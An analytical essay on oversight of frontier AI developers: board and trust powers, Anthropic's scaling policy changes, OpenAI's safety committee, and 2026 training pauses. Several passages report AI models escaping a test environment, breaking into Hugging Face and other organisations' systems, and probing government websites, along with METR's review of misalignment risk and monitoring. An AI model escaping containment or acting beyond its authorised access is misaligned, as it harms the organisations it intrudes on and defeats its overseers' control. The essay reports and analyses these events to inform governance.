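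A middle course is to let a few selected people sue. California's attorney general can already authorise a private person to bring a charity case in the public's name, an arrangement called relator status. A legislature could create something similar for PBCs, letting the state permit a safety organisation to sue but refuse a competitor. Judges could also only order the board to obtain missing evidence and decide again, without awarding the plaintiff money. This would remove most of the financial reward for bringing a weak case.

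New laws may be slow to arrive. A report from NYU Law (2026) finds that legislation on companies with a social purpose has slowed over the past five years. It leaves open whether this is because the states already have enough such laws or because they have lost interest.

### Does a mediator have to be hard to sue?

Blair and Stout, who opposed letting employees sue the board, would have seen much of this weakness as an advantage. If employees and investors could each sue whenever the other group received more, judges would make the final decision instead of the board. Blair and Stout's work on trust also suggests that such lawsuits could make directors more selfish by treating them as likely cheats.

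This argument is persuasive when applied to contributors, who can withhold their work or money next time if the board treats them badly. It is much weaker when the public loses out, because the public has nothing to withhold and never agreed to let the board make the final decision. If a board is hard to sue, the public has little control over it unless trustees or a regulator can intervene.

The public doesn't necessarily need the right to sue over every balancing decision. Blair and Stout worried about lawsuits between people competing for the same money, but an attorney general who sues to stop a dangerous test isn't seeking a share of it. Having one public enforcer also avoids conflicting demands from millions of plaintiffs. A court could let directors decide how to divide profits, and even how to weigh most risks, while requiring them to have seen the relevant safety evidence and to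 have no conflict of interest.

That would preserve most of a mediating board's discretion, but it would protect the public only from careless or self-interested decisions. Directors who studied the evidence honestly and accepted too much risk would still win in court. Stopping them would require a fixed legal limit on risk, which a regulator could enforce without reviewing how the board had balanced stakeholders' interests.

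## What boards and trustees have done when safety and revenue conflicted

Outsiders can seldom sue a board for accepting too much risk, so the best guide to how a board will treat them is its past conduct. The main positions predict different conduct. A board that balances interests well should delay a dangerous model if the delay does contributors little harm, while a committee that serves only a mission should delay it even if the harm is great. Bebchuk and Tallarita would expect directors to go along with management in both cases, while Fried and Reiter fear that directors will occasionally do something drastic.

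In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted the training of new models, and Anthropic also withdrew a promise about when it would do so. It is much less clear what part the directors, trustees and OpenAI's safety committee played in these decisions.

### Who approves a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version in force since July, staff write a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, then normally decide whether the report is adequate and whether plans to develop or release models can go ahead. The policy requires executives to leave such decisions to the directors in only one special case, which largely answers Kevin Frazier's question about whether they must do so.

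| Decision | Anthropic's board | The trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk report and the plans based on it | Receives the decision afterwards | Receives the decision afterwards |
| Risk report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals | Must approve | Must approve |
| Choice of outside reviewers | Gives advice | Must approve |
| Change to the policy | Must approve | Gives advice |

The special case concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to what rivals' models already pose. Suppose attackers would have a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe with the new model, but a 1 in 250 chance with a rival's. The marginal risk is 1 in 1,000. If the executives argue that the model's benefits justify the full 1 in 200 risk, they can decide alone. If their case depends mainly on the marginal risk, the board and the trust must both approve the report.

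*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as additional oversight for special cases. The safeguard is sensible because "our rivals are just as dangerous" is a tempting excuse. But it also gives executives a reason to claim that the full risk is acceptable when they are really relying on the comparison with rivals. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives, interprets the policy and so may also decide whether the special case applies.

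Directors who learn of a decision afterwards can still overrule the chief executive, and the trustees can replace four of the directors, but both groups may have little time to act before a release.

OpenAI also leaves the first decision to management, and its *Preparedness Framework* gives the Safety and Security Committee "oversight" of that decision. The word suggests the committee's approval is not a routine step, although the agreement with California refers to a right of approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, forbids releasing a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI must also document why it considers that risk acceptable.

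### The trust's appointments

The main power of Anthropic's trustees is to choose directors, and the public can see when they use it. In February 2026 they gained the right to elect a majority of the board, well before the four-year deadline. But when Jay Kreps gave up his seat in May, they left it empty for more than four months. In that time Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and the company paused some training and prepared to sell shares to the public.

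The trust has also been short of trustees. Anthropic designed it in 2023 for five members, but Ben Bernanke's appointment brought it to only four, and it still had four in October. None of them was an AI safety researcher by profession.

There may be good reasons for the delays, since a hasty choice of director could do more harm than a vacancy. No evidence has emerged that the vacancy changed the result of a vote. But it left the chief executive with a casting vote on an evenly divided board, so trustees worried about management's influence would have had a strong reason to hurry.

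### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. In the version that took effect on 24 February, Anthropic changed many of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot promise to follow these recommendations alone.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contributors disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause even if other developers did not. One conceded that an early account of such commitments was not explicit about this, but thought it would be odd to assume an exception for when rivals kept going. Anthropic's new policy mostly supports that contributor's reading, since it describes the old commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

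Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. A board that cared only about the public might accept this argument. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and continuing is also more profitable than stopping.

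Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research. First, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. With a six-month lead, this promise would last roughly six months. Second, it will delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own safeguards are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race if even one of those competitors has not contained the risk.

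The board and the trust probably both took part in the change. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. If the same rule applied in February, the directors approved the new version and the trustees gave advice. Anthropic's (2026) change log does not record how the directors voted or what the trustees advised. The trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board, also in February, so determined trustees would have had considerable influence.

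Two later revisions suggest the opposite. On 2 April Anthropic added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. On 29 April it gave the trust the right to request outside reviews of risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. The trustees may have asked for these rights after seeing the February version, or management may have offered them.

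Critics who expect boards to give profit more weight over time can fairly cite the February change as evidence, because the directors dropped an expensive promise before it had cost the company much. The change is weaker evidence of how the directors would act in an emergency, which Anthropic faced within six months.

### OpenAI's committee after the July break-in

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, told The Associated Press that it considers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which could include a chatbot harming its users' mental health or helping to make weapons (Fortune (2025)).

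The committee's clearest public test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said that the committee was overseeing its review of the incident and receiving regular briefings on new restrictions in its research systems and their downsides. OpenAI also deactivated the unreleased prototype involved and promised to take the completed review to the committee. This shows that the committee had information and a formal role, but not whether it asked for any of the restrictions, rejected a weaker plan or simply listened.

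On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had "critical" hacking abilities. It slowed Astra's development and added testing and security work before any release, as its Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A rule the company had written in advance seems to have worked. Executives did not have to decide under pressure whether such a model deserved special treatment, though they still had to judge that it might have reached the threshold.

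OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, so monitoring $1 billion worth of computing would cost about $200 million. These are real sacrifices, but the announcement does not mention the committee or the board.

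*OpenAI Report Card* is less flattering about the period before the break-in. It counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over about two years, including the Preparedness team shortly before the break-in. Campaigners wrote the report, and a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere. Still, if the committee was an active overseer, it presumably had a view on the closures, and OpenAI has not said what that view was.

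### Pauses and a delayed release

OpenAI again paused training of its latest models in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. It would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A few days later it delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The table lists the main interruptions at both companies.

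| When | Decision | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI stops some training for two weeks and holds its largest run | Break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's possible hacking abilities |
| Disclosed around 1 September | Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models for several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its latest models | Need for additional safeguards |
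| 28 September | OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour |

The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company postponing a product over safety. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI was also facing public anger and several state investigations, and technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. It is therefore hard to tell whether Christiano, who had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier, influenced the decision.

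In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about two weeks later the company revealed it had paused some training for several weeks. The two statements are compatible, because a company can pause when its policy does not require it to. In August, Anthropic did roughly what it had refused to promise in February, which counts against the simplest version of the drift argument.

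None of these decisions can yet be traced to OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. Employees are a more visible influence. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Dario Amodei, Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. Nolan reports that some people in the industry thought the letter had led directly to the pauses.

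Many employees with large stakes in a developer publicly asked for caution, which complicates the theory that such employees push it towards profit. However, a rule that slowed every company would cost them less than a pause at their own. The pauses are also a poor test of the boards, because in the summer of 2026 many contributors wanted to slow down, and the companies risked lawsuits and embarrassment shortly before selling shares to the public.

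Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing. A board could help make pauses more predictable by deciding in advance what would trigger one and what evidence would be needed to end one.

### What outside assessors found

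*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers for SaferAI, a research organisation. It used 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave each company a score, supporting quotations and suggestions on every criterion. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%.

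The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20% and a company following the best available practice would have scored 75%. Stelling and colleagues found that it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and that many companies said only that they "may consider" pausing. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero.

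These scores assess documents rather than conduct, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They also involve subjective judgment, and Anthropic's score predates the February rewrite. The documents matter partly because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, which gives companies a reason both to keep their promises and to make fewer of them.

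In October 2026 METR, an evaluation group that first proposed policies of this kind, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples missing from the public version, which made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

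This is more informative than a score because METR could compare the public account with some of the private evidence. It is also awkward for the board and the trust, which receive the full reports and have not publicly raised the same doubts. But if Anthropic arranged the review under its current policy, the trustees approved METR as the reviewer, which would be one of their most useful known acts.

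On 18 November, in the week Anthropic went public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February policy change, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), and counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

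A long list of signatures shows that distrust is widespread, but it does not measure how well the trustees have done their job. Anthropic had already argued, in response to criticism of the policy change, that a company that stops alone may leave the world less safe. On the more general charge of racing, it can point to its endorsement of coordinated slowing, but neither answer explains what the trust contributed.

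### Telling a quiet committee from a weak one

A committee that never blocks a release may be weak, or it may have persuaded the company to fix problems months earlier. It may also have good reasons for saying nothing publicly, since executives might be less frank with directors who publish every disagreement, and an announcement that a model failed a security review could help attackers. Christiano, who is well placed to judge but had only just joined OpenAI's committee, wrote that its other members, the rest of the board and the company's leaders were taking the risks seriously.

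Outsiders can learn very little about a committee's effectiveness from an unbroken record of approvals. Suppose an effective committee solves most problems early and blocks only one release in 20, while a weak one blocks none. The effective committee would have about a 60% chance of approving ten releases in a row. After seeing those ten approvals, someone who initially thought the committee was equally likely to be effective or weak should still give it a 37% chance of being effective.

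Suppose the company also publishes how many plans it changed at the committee's request. If an effective committee would change 30% of plans and a weak one 2%, three changes in ten plans would be about 320 times as likely under the effective committee. A company could inflate this number by submitting plans with obvious faults for the committee to correct, so it would also need to describe the important changes, after a delay if they were sensitive.

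It would also help if Anthropic published when its trustees received each risk report and when it released the models covered. Outsiders could then see whether the trustees had any chance to object. OpenAI could publish the same dates for its committee, along with how many hours the committee's members and staff spent on each review.

A company can test its power to stop a system even if it has never had to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to show that they have used this power or tested it in front of independent observers, or to admit that they have done neither. Without such evidence, they write, the power is "a claim, not a fact". OpenAI's committee could order a halt to a training run on an agreed day and publish how long the engineers took to comply. This drill would show that the order reached the right people and that the machines stopped, but not that the directors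 were willing to give the order when billions of dollars depended on it.

Votes on policy are easier to disclose than decisions about particular models, because they seldom involve technical secrets. Anthropic could publish how its directors voted on the February rewrite and what the trustees advised. If the trustees objected and the board overrode them, the trust was independent but had too little influence. If the trustees agreed to the rewrite, they could explain why they thought the public was better off without the promise.
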